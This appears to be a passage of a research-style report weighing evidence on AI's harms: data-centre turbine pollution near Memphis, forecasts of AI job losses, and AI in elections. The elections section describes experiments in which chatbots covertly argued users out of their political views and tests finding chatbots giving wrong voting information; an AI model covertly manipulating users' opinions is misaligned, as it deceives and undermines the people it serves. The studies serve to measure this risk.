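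The estimates for backup generators are less certain. Han, Wu and colleagues calculate that Virginia's generators cause 13 to 19 deaths and $220 to $300 million in health costs a year. Masley finds this implausible, partly because the costs would offset at least a fifth of the tax revenue that two counties earn from data centres. But the harm could be that large relative to the taxes. A better objection is that the generators emitted only about 7% of what their permits allowed in 2023, which would reduce the health costs to $150 to $210 million. They could emit far more in a long regional blackout.

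### The turbines at Southaven

The clearest evidence of local harm comes from Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, powers its Colossus 2 data centre there with gas turbines. By May 2026 the turbines together had about as much capacity as the largest nuclear reactor in the United States. Mississippi treats them as mobile and temporary, so they do not need the permits that a permanent power station would need.

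Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs. From April to July 2026, the amount over the area within 5 km of the turbines was about 50% higher than in the previous two years, the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations. There is strong evidence that the turbines caused the increase, which grew as more turbines arrived and extended downwind of them. The two nearest power stations would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the same increase.

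About 116,000 people live in the area where nitrogen dioxide rose most. Of these, 76% are Black, 27% are below the poverty line, and two-thirds live in Tennessee, whose government did not authorise the turbines. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitors are about 25 km away, outside the affected area.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause 4.4 early deaths a year, or about 8.5 if they use a more recent study of how particles affect death rates. More than 80% of the deaths are outside Mississippi, and half are more than about 150 km away, because the deadly particles take hours to form. The estimate leaves out childhood asthma and other direct effects of nitrogen dioxide, the harms neighbours are most likely to suffer.

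Residents of Memphis had already raised concerns about temporary turbines at another large AI data centre. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes*, estimated the health cost of those turbines at up to $160 million a year. That is more than three times Qiang and colleagues' estimate of $49 million for the Southaven turbines, although the two sites have similar estimated emissions of nitrogen oxides. The gap suggests that cost estimates for a single site are very rough, even when the pollution is easy to see.

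Equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust would prevent nearly all of these deaths. Over 30 years, fitting it to new turbines would prevent damage worth about 1.5 times its cost. But the damage prevented during one temporary stay, or within Mississippi alone, is worth less than the equipment costs. Qiang and colleagues therefore propose emission standards that still apply when a turbine moves to another site.

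The extra nitrogen dioxide would soon disappear if the operator cleaned up or removed the turbines, but the deaths are irreversible. Air pollution at this scale is a serious harm but far from a catastrophe. Even at 1,262 deaths a year, American data centres would take almost 800 years to cause a million deaths. The worldwide toll is probably higher, especially where power stations burn more coal near large cities, but it would have to be many times higher to approach Chin's threshold of several million deaths within a lifetime.

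About 70% of Americans oppose having a data centre near them, according to a survey that Watten and colleagues cite. Many cities and towns have resisted projects or temporarily banned them, and legislators in several states have proposed wider bans. This opposition can protect a town's water and air, or persuade a developer to pay for new pipes. It is much less help to people who live near the coal plants in West Virginia, or to PJM's customers in other states, because they have no say in whether the town approves the project.

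## The forecast that AI will destroy 100 million American jobs

In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They got the figure by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines could perform, which is different from estimating how many people would lose their jobs. Lost work is harder to measure than pollution because nobody records the jobs that employers decide not to fill. Payroll records up to June 2026 show no general loss of jobs, but they do show a growing shortfall in work for people in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of that shortfall AI caused.

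### How the Senate staff reached 97 million

The forecast comes from the Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025). HELP stands for Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and Sanders is the committee's senior minority member. The staff made their estimate in four steps:

1. They took 15,638 tasks, covering 774 occupations, from O*NET, a catalogue of American occupations that the Department of Labor sponsors.
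2. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate whether AI or other machines could automate each task within ten years: not at all, with a human in the loop, partly or fully.
3. They combined the ratings for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, and converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced.
4. They multiplied this percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results.

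The projected losses totaled 97 million jobs, equal to nearly three-fifths of the roughly 166 million Americans who now have jobs. The staff's table gives exact numbers, including 3,310,372 jobs lost in fast food, but no ten-year forecast can be that precise.

The ratings in the second step measure something close to exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. The forecast goes wrong in the third step, which turns this into a share of jobs lost. The staff predict, for example, that machines will replace 40% of registered nurses. If machines took over 40% of the work of a hospital's ten nurses, six could do the rest, provided the remaining tasks could be regrouped into six jobs. But if cheaper care let the hospital treat two-thirds more patients, it would still need all ten. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* gives the example of radiologists,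 who are busier and better paid than ever even though AI can already outperform them at some of their work.

Exposure can also understate job losses. A company that automates 80% of the work in a call centre may close the whole centre and send the remaining calls abroad. So exposure is a reasonable guide to which occupations will change, but not to how many people each will employ.

The staff also blur this distinction when they write that Goldman Sachs predicted the worldwide loss of "300 million full-time jobs to automation". The bank's 2023 article said that AI could *expose* the equivalent of 300 million jobs to automation.

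The staff asked about automated machines as well as AI, so much of the forecast isn't about chatbots. In the forecast, the twenty worst-hit occupations lose 32 million jobs, about half of them in mainly physical work such as serving fast food, stocking shelves, cleaning and nursing. To replace these workers, companies would need cheap and reliable robots in almost every kitchen, warehouse and hospital by 2035.

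Even 97 million lost jobs would not necessarily mean mass unemployment. American employers laid off 1.6 million people in October 2026, the lowest figure since mid-2024, according to Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026). At that rate they would lay off 192 million people in ten years, about twice the staff's total. A layoff does not always destroy a job, since the employer may refill the post, but the comparison shows that unemployment depends heavily on whether people find other work.

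The staff argue that new jobs won't replace the lost ones, because a factory worker can't retrain as a programmer if AI can do the programming too. They also cite research that found automation displaced more work than it created between 1987 and 2016. The first point is a good reason to doubt that workers will move into new jobs as they have in the past. The second is weaker, because total American employment grew over those years.

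The title says that AI and automation "could destroy nearly 100 million" jobs. In the text, the staff concede that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that their analysis has all of ChatGPT's limitations. They call the result one potential future, in which corporations push ahead aggressively. These caveats are honest but omit the main problem, which is that even if ChatGPT had rated every task perfectly, the staff would have had no evidence on how many workers employers would dismiss or how many they would hire for other work.

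The caveat also got lost as the figure spread. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* mentioned that ChatGPT had produced the analysis, but not that the staff doubted it. Sanders wrote in an op-ed that AI and robotics "will allow" companies to wipe out tens of millions of decent-paying jobs. The 97 million figure is an exaggeration as a forecast, but it is more defensible as a rough count of jobs in occupations that machines might change.

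### Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more testable prediction in May 2025. He warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

The earliest of those dates has passed, and unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). For unemployment to reach 10% by the latest date, May 2030, about 10 million more people would have to be out of work, or 250,000 more every month from now on. Reaching 20% would take about 28 million more.

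The two halves of the warning are also hard to reconcile. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reproduces a count of about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States. If a fifth of these were entry-level, losing half of those entry-level jobs would put 3.2 million people out of work and raise unemployment to about 6%. Even losing half of *all* 31.9 million would raise it only to about 13%. A broader definition of white-collar work would give higher figures, but unemployment near 20% would still require the losses to spread well beyond entry-level office workers. They might spread, because people without wages spend less in shops and restaurants, which then need fewer staff, but that further step needs separate evidence.

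| | Sanders's staff | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | October 2035 | Between May 2026 and May 2030 |
| Average pace required | 800,000 jobs replaced a month over the decade | 250,000 to 660,000 more unemployed a month from now |
| Technology required | AI, plus cheap robots for physical work | AI that can do most junior office work |
| What employers must do | Cut staff in proportion to the tasks automated | Stop hiring most beginners, then cut experienced staff too |
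| What must not happen | Enough new jobs, or more demand for the old ones | The same, within four years |

Others have repeated the warning in a stronger form. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) brief intended to separate hype from reality, says Amodei predicted that half of white-collar jobs would be lost and unemployment would reach 20%. It omits that he was referring to entry-level jobs and that 20% was the top of his range.

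### What the payroll records show

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million of these workers each month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They first published the paper in August 2025 and revised it a year later. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using task ratings from the same earlier research that Sanders's staff built on. Unlike Sanders's staff, they then checked how employment had changed in each group.

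They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Employment grew by about 6% in their sample, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026.

The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25. In the two most exposed groups of occupations, their employment fell by about 11%. In the other three it rose by about 10%. The calculation is:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

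Employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI is about 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment among other workers their age. The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell by 11%. The 19% figure is the gap between those occupations and the others, and it can widen without any overall loss of jobs. A young person who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer widens it twice, by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other. In 2022, 57% of young workers were in exposed occupations, so a shift of about 9% of them to other occupations would have been enough to create the whole gap. Movement is probably not the full explanation, though, because total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 2% while employment in every older age group grew.

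The shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Since 2022, young workers already in these jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them. The drop in hiring fits the idea that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience, so a firm can keep its senior accountants and manage with fewer trainees.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to sort requests to its model Claude into those that hand over a task and those that ask for help with one. Young workers' employment fell most in jobs where people mainly hand tasks over, and was flat or rising in jobs where AI mainly helps. High interest rates alone would not obviously explain this pattern.

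### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap, and they give several reasons for caution.

Education may account for part of the gap between the most and least exposed groups. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the researchers adjust for this, the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller figure is better if something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, but the larger one is better if AI hurts graduates because it can do the work they trained for. The payroll records aren't enough to determine which figure is right.

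The pandemic is another possible explanation. Young people's employment in exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise. But relative employment was back to its old level by late 2022 and kept falling for more than three years, which a return to normal doesn't explain.

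The third caveat is that ADP's clients are larger than the average firm. A large government survey shows a gap of only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll records. The two sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. This suggests that the effect is real in offices but that the 19% figure may not hold for the whole country.

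The most serious rival explanation is remote work. Beginners learn less from colleagues they rarely meet in person, so employers may prefer people who already know the job. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. High exposure to AI and to remote work, analysed separately, each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When Lambert and Schindler analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero.

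Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same thing with payroll records, and their gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. They also found that young workers' employment lagged in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as those of bank tellers and receptionists, a lag that remote work can't directly explain. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and advertisements, which are less reliable than payrolls but cover far more employers. For now, it seems reasonable to think that both AI and remote work have reduced hiring of beginners, in unknown proportions.

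Some of the studies that found no effect are easier to reconcile with the payroll records. The Budget Lab at Yale examined the mix of occupations in the American economy over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found that the share of workers in highly exposed jobs had hardly changed. The researchers wrote for Brookings that their method might miss a small disruption but would detect a very large one. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large fall in their employment would barely change the national mix.

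*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Most employers had encouraged chatbot use and workers said they were more productive, but neither pay nor hours had changed. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 2% after two years, including in early-career jobs. This is the strongest evidence against a large early effect because it uses official records and has narrow margins of error. But the records end in December 2024. SIEPR notes that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls, the American decline became notable only in 2024, so the Danish data may end too early to show much of an effect.

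Firms that adopt AI have not generally shrunk. SIEPR cites a study of customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, in which employment grew by 10% in the two years after a firm adopted AI. But growing firms can more easily afford new software, so their growth may have led them to adopt AI. Adopters may also have taken customers, and therefore jobs, from rivals. In Census Bureau data, only 5% of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, with as many gains as losses.

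### The labour market in autumn 2026

The most recent figures look nothing like either forecast. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). They have added an average of 70,000 a month this year, according to the same article. New weekly claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, although Thanksgiving probably reduced the number (Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026)). There are nearly 7.4 million job openings, mostly in white-collar sectors such as finance, and 6.9 million unemployed people.

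Unemployment also fell because 178,000 people left the workforce in November, and the official rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a broader rate that includes graduates aged 22 to 25 who said they wanted a job, even if they weren't searching for one. In the summer of 2026, this rate was nearly two percentage points higher than the standard one, but it had not risen significantly since earlier summers or relative to older graduates. The survey samples are much smaller than ADP's, so they might not show a modest rise. The broader rate also counts graduates who take jobs in cafés as employed, so it doesn't measure whether graduates find work that uses their degrees.

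Employers increasingly name AI when they announce layoffs. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. That is about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of all layoffs. The monthly count varies widely, from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than admitting they hired too many people during the pandemic. But the count also leaves out jobs that employers left unfilled.

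Irwin and Brown describe an attempt to estimate those empty posts. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. That estimate depends on the trend line, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. If AI caused that entire fall, it would be about 16,000 jobs a month, a fifteenth of the pace now needed to reach Amodei's lower figure.

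AI also doesn't always hurt junior workers. Bartesian, a Chicago company that makes cocktail machines, told the Associated Press that AI tools had reduced its need for senior executives, who fell from 50% of its staff to 10% in five years. It now prefers to hire junior people to run the tools. But Bartesian seems to be an exception. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) describes an OECD survey in which nearly half of employers who had cut staff because of AI said younger workers suffered more, while 9% said older workers did.

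### What losing a job does to people

Job loss can be a serious harm even when it is rare. Goldman Sachs studied more than 15,000 Americans who lost their jobs between 2016 and 2025, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*. From 2025, workers whom AI had probably displaced took about a month longer than others to find work, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The bank guessed who these workers were from their occupation and industry, because the survey didn't ask about AI. In earlier research, it found that workers displaced by technology since 1979 had slower income growth and stayed at greater risk of losing another job.

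Losing a job can also shorten a person's life. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) studied men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. In the year after the loss, their death rate was 50 to 100% higher than it would otherwise have been, and it was still 10 to 15% higher twenty years later.

These results allow a rough estimate of how many people would die if Amodei's forecast came true. Suppose that 3 in 1,000 people of working age die in a normal year. If 10 million more people lost their jobs and their death rate rose by 50 to 100%, 15,000 to 30,000 more of them would die in the first year. With 28 million more unemployed, it would be 42,000 to 84,000. These estimates are probably too high for young workers, who have less to lose than a steelworker with twenty years' service. This many deaths would be a very serious harm, but far fewer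 than the several million in Chin's definition of catastrophe.

The people now most affected are young and were never hired, so the better comparison is with people who leave university in a recession. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared within ten. They caught up because employers started hiring again. If AI permanently removes the jobs in which people learn a profession, today's graduates may never catch up, and firms will eventually run short of experienced staff.

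### From lost jobs to political breakdown

Unemployment could be catastrophic if it severely disrupted the political order. For that to happen, AI would have to replace many workers who then couldn't find other jobs, governments would have to fail to help them, and the resulting anger would have to bring down political institutions, not just a government.

There is some evidence for the first of these steps, mainly the shortfall among young workers, but its scale is small so far. Cost, regulation and habit slow employers' adoption of AI, and only about a quarter of American business establishments use it. Employers in law, finance and medicine have been especially cautious because of privacy and liability. But these barriers could weaken quickly. Brookings reports that when businesses build Claude into their own software, 77% of the tasks they give it are for automation, compared with about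 half in ordinary chats.

The second step has less support. Displaced workers search for longer, and 28% of unemployed Americans have been out of work for at least 27 weeks, but there are more vacancies than unemployed people. AI has created some of those vacancies. Goldman Sachs estimates that since 2022, data centres have created 319,000 construction jobs beyond the industry's normal growth. These jobs are temporary, and a laid-off copywriter can't become an electrician in a month. But for unemployment to reach 20%, AI would have to eliminate jobs faster than the rest of the economy could create them for several years.

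Governments can intervene at the third step. In an ordinary recession, the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, cuts interest rates so that people borrow and spend more. It has room to do so, since economists expect it to raise its rate to about 4.1% in December 2026 because of inflation. But lower rates would help much less if companies met the new demand with AI instead of workers. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, proposes that governments use tax revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, rather than rely on cash payments. This would work even if private employers needed fewer people, as long as the government could tax the gains.

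Sanders's staff suggest a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. A firm that needed the same number of hours would have to employ a quarter more people. But each hour would cost 25% more, which would give the firm a stronger reason to automate the work.

The last step is the hardest to predict. Unemployment in Spain and Greece passed 25% in the 2010s, higher than Amodei's worst case, and both remained democracies. Mass unemployment preceded the end of German democracy in the early 1930s, but defeat in war, a harsh peace and weak institutions also contributed, and historians still disagree about how much each mattered. These examples suggest that mass unemployment is dangerous mainly where the political system is already fragile. Elections are also a safeguard, because they let angry voters remove a government peacefully. In November 2026 American voters, many of them frustrated by the cost of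 living, gave the Democrats control of Congress.

But none of these countries faced a permanent fall in the need for human work. Spanish workers could expect employers to need them again, and could strike in the meantime. If AI made most workers unnecessary, they might gradually lose political influence as well as wages, and past recessions would be a poor guide to what followed. Job loss could therefore lead to catastrophe, but only the first step has begun, and there is no good way to estimate the probability of the rest from the evidence.

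### The claim that nothing is happening

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, has called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense" (quoted in Fairlie and Wu) and argues that AI increases the demand for labour. NVIDIA profits when companies buy AI, but the national figures support his view. Unemployment is low, and SIEPR reports that since 2022 it has risen slightly less among the workers most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than among the least exposed (0.85).

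But national figures are too imprecise to justify a word as strong as "complete". If AI had left 200,000 young people without a job, and all of them were looking for work, the unemployment rate would be only about 0.1 percentage points higher, which is too small a difference to notice among the month's other changes. The Labor Department has just revised its job counts for September and October by 78,000 after two months of collecting better data.

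Like the Danish study, the reassuring studies from Yale and from Lambert and Schindler are out of date, because their data stop in 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen, who also dismisses AI layoffs as an excuse, says that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. If he is right, studies of earlier years would have found little effect regardless of what was about to happen, and we can learn very little from them about the AI that employers are buying now.

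## The forecast that AI falsehoods would upend elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, which hosts the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, warned in *The Global Risks Report 2024* that false information might "radically disrupt electoral processes" in several countries within two years. It feared that AI would make falsehoods cheaper to produce and more convincing. Those two years have passed, while the forecasts about jobs still have years to run. The 2024 elections brought far fewer AI fakes than many people expected, and there is little sign that fakes decided a national result. But AI has since become much better at changing people's minds, so the predicted disruption may still happen.

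The indirect harm in the forecast is a loss of shared trust in news and election results. This part of the forecast is much harder to check because vote counts can't measure that loss.

### What the ranking measured

The Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation first among 34 global risks for the next two years, ahead of extreme weather. Nearly three billion people were due to vote in that time. The Forum thought voters might stop accepting new governments as legitimate, which could lead to unrest and terrorism and, in more extreme cases, to the collapse of a state. It gave no probability for any of these outcomes.

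The ranking shows how worried a group of people were. According to the World Economic Forum's *Appendix B* (2024), 1,312 people from its networks in business, government, universities and civil society scored the severity of each risk from 1 to 7 in the autumn of 2023, and the Forum averaged the scores. Misinformation scored 4.7, while war between states came fifth with 4.2. A war could do more damage than false rumours, so respondents probably considered how likely each risk was as well as how severe it would be. The survey question did not ask for probabilities, so it is unclear how much likelihood affected the scores.

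Another question did ask which crises were most likely in 2024. Respondents picked up to five from a list of 20, and 53% picked AI-generated misinformation. The 53% doesn't measure how likely they thought it was, because someone who gave it a 10% chance could still pick it if most of the other crises seemed less likely.

The top-ranked risk was also broader than AI, since the Forum defined it as persistent false information of any kind. The same respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 29th. But the Forum referred to "AI-driven" misinformation in its press release, *Global Risks 2024* (2024), and IBTimes UK soon went further with the headline *AI-Powered Misinformation Is The World's Biggest Short-Term Threat, Claims New Report*. Misinformation topped the two-year ranking again in January 2025, as Delaney (2025) reported in *Disinformation and societal polarisation among top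 near-term risks*.

The Forum also asked over 11,000 business leaders about threats to their own countries, and most were less alarmed. Misinformation came sixth in the United States, 11th in Britain and 22nd in South Africa. It came first in India, which makes India's 2024 election a good test of the forecast.

### What reviews of the 2024 elections found

Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, studied WhatsApp data donated by people in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. AI generated only about 1.1% of the images, and most of those were harmless greetings, religious pictures and patriotic art. The figure is a lower bound because some AI images are hard to recognise, and it doesn't cover video or sound. Even so, it is far from the flood of deepfakes that commentators had predicted.

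Counts from other countries were also low. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during that year's European elections, mostly among people who already agreed with them. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found that AI played a part in 6% of about 1,000 examples of election misinformation.

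The most notorious American fake was a January 2024 phone call that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated it on that scale. Two of the most widespread falsehoods of the campaign, that immigrants were eating pets and that the government was mishandling hurricane relief, spread with little help from AI.

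The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offered an explanation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They took known political uses of AI from elections around the world and estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI. Half of the uses weren't deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. They concluded that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply. Schneier agrees in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, adding that people share political content partly to show which side they are on. A picture shared for that reason doesn't need to be convincing.

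All these reviews could have missed fakes that nobody noticed, and a list of known cases can't show how many people changed their votes. The reviews are strong evidence against a flood of influential fakes in 2024, but weaker evidence that the few successful ones had no effect.

### How persuasive AI has become

Most fears in 2024 were about forged pictures and recordings, but a chatbot can also change people's minds by arguing with them. *AI chatbots can influence voters* (AFP, 2025) describes experiments before the 2024 election in which chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. About one in 25 American participants changed their stated vote, as did roughly one in ten in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a third of the effect remained after a month.

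In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with the best human persuaders they could recruit. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

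AI shifted opinion by about 13 points compared with the control group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics, had been paid to research them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Professional canvassers shifted it by 6.9 points.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, debaters who had practised against it did just as well. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were true, and participants largely could not tell which claims were false.

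The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to a canvasser from a firm that had long raised money for the charity. Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers by 7 pence.

But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A campaign would therefore get much more from these conversations in the last weeks before a vote, when every rival is also competing for attention.

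### Why persuasive chatbots may not move many votes

A message has to reach voters before it can persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates these steps, calling them "receive" and "accept", and compares the cost of persuading voters by chatbot with the cost of ordinary campaigning. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only the "accept" step, because they paid people to talk with the chatbot.

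*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. The study randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, but people in one of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

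Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale of opinion, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, about a tenfold difference. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through a political argument.

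This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily change people's politics in passing, but it doesn't show whether hidden arguments are weak or people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The subject might come up more often during a heated campaign, and some people ask chatbots for political advice unprompted.

Even a 1-point effect could matter if one company's chatbot reached enough voters. Suppose 40% of voters used a chatbot that covertly favoured one candidate, and it moved 1% of them from the opponent to that candidate. That would shift 0.4% of all votes and change the gap between the candidates by 0.8 points, which could decide a very close election.

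Campaigns that send texts have a harder time reaching voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent over 3 million texts before the November 2026 midterms, leading to about 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI. If one in 25 of those voters changed their vote, as in the American experiment, the firm would have persuaded about 1,400 people, or one for every 2,100 texts. If the effect faded as it did in that experiment, fewer than 500 would still be persuaded after a month. That would be a small gain in a national race, but it could decide a local one, and texts are cheap.

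### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns eventually used AI on a large scale. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that spending on AI-generated political ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million in 2026. More than 90% of it supported Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), but the Democrats won easily. The winners included Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and James Talarico in Texas, both targets of hostile AI videos. One ad, which was obviously not real footage, showed El-Sayed and his allies hiding in a Trojan horse.

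Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI ads had won the Republicans many late votes, they should have done better than their polls, not worse. But this is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and the Republicans might have lost by even more without the ads. The result makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

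Foreign governments also struggled to find an audience. CNA reports that three groups of China-linked accounts got most of their attention from within their own circles, and that Russian and Iranian efforts appeared minimal.

There was firmer evidence that chatbots gave voters wrong information without anyone intending it. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The testers asked realistic questions about candidates and voting. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, such as a deadline later than the real one.

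Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers partly used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared this interface with the ordinary web version and got similar results.

Error rates also depend on what testers ask and what they count as an error. Across all its questions, the nonprofit found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one in almost 40%, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. Neither figure measures how many people lost their chance to vote. If a million voters each asked one question about how to vote, a 5.9% rate would produce 59,000 potentially misleading answers, but many of those voters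 would see the right date elsewhere. These errors are a direct harm, and a serious one for anyone who misses a deadline because of them, but there is no sign that they changed an election result.

### Exaggerated, premature or self-defeating

A warning that prevents harm can look foolish afterward. Programmers spent years repairing computers that might have misread the year 2000, few important systems failed, and people still argue about whether the repairs were necessary. The warnings about elections also prompted precautions. PolitiFact lists laws in 16 states, a federal ban on AI voices in robocalls and new rules at AI companies, and quotes a researcher who thought the attention had made a difference.

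The three explanations for the quiet elections lead us to expect different evidence:

| If the alarm was | We should find that |
|---|---|
| Exaggerated | AI fakes have little effect even where nothing restrains them |
| Premature | Their effect grows from one election to the next as AI improves and more people use it |
| Self-defeating | They do more damage where precautions are missing, and companies' records show that they stopped many serious attempts |

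The best test would compare similar places with and without precautions. About 30 states now have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, so researchers could compare close races in those states with close races elsewhere, before and after each law. This wouldn't isolate the effect of company rules, which apply across the country. To measure that effect, researchers would need records of what the companies refused or removed, and social media companies control much of that data.

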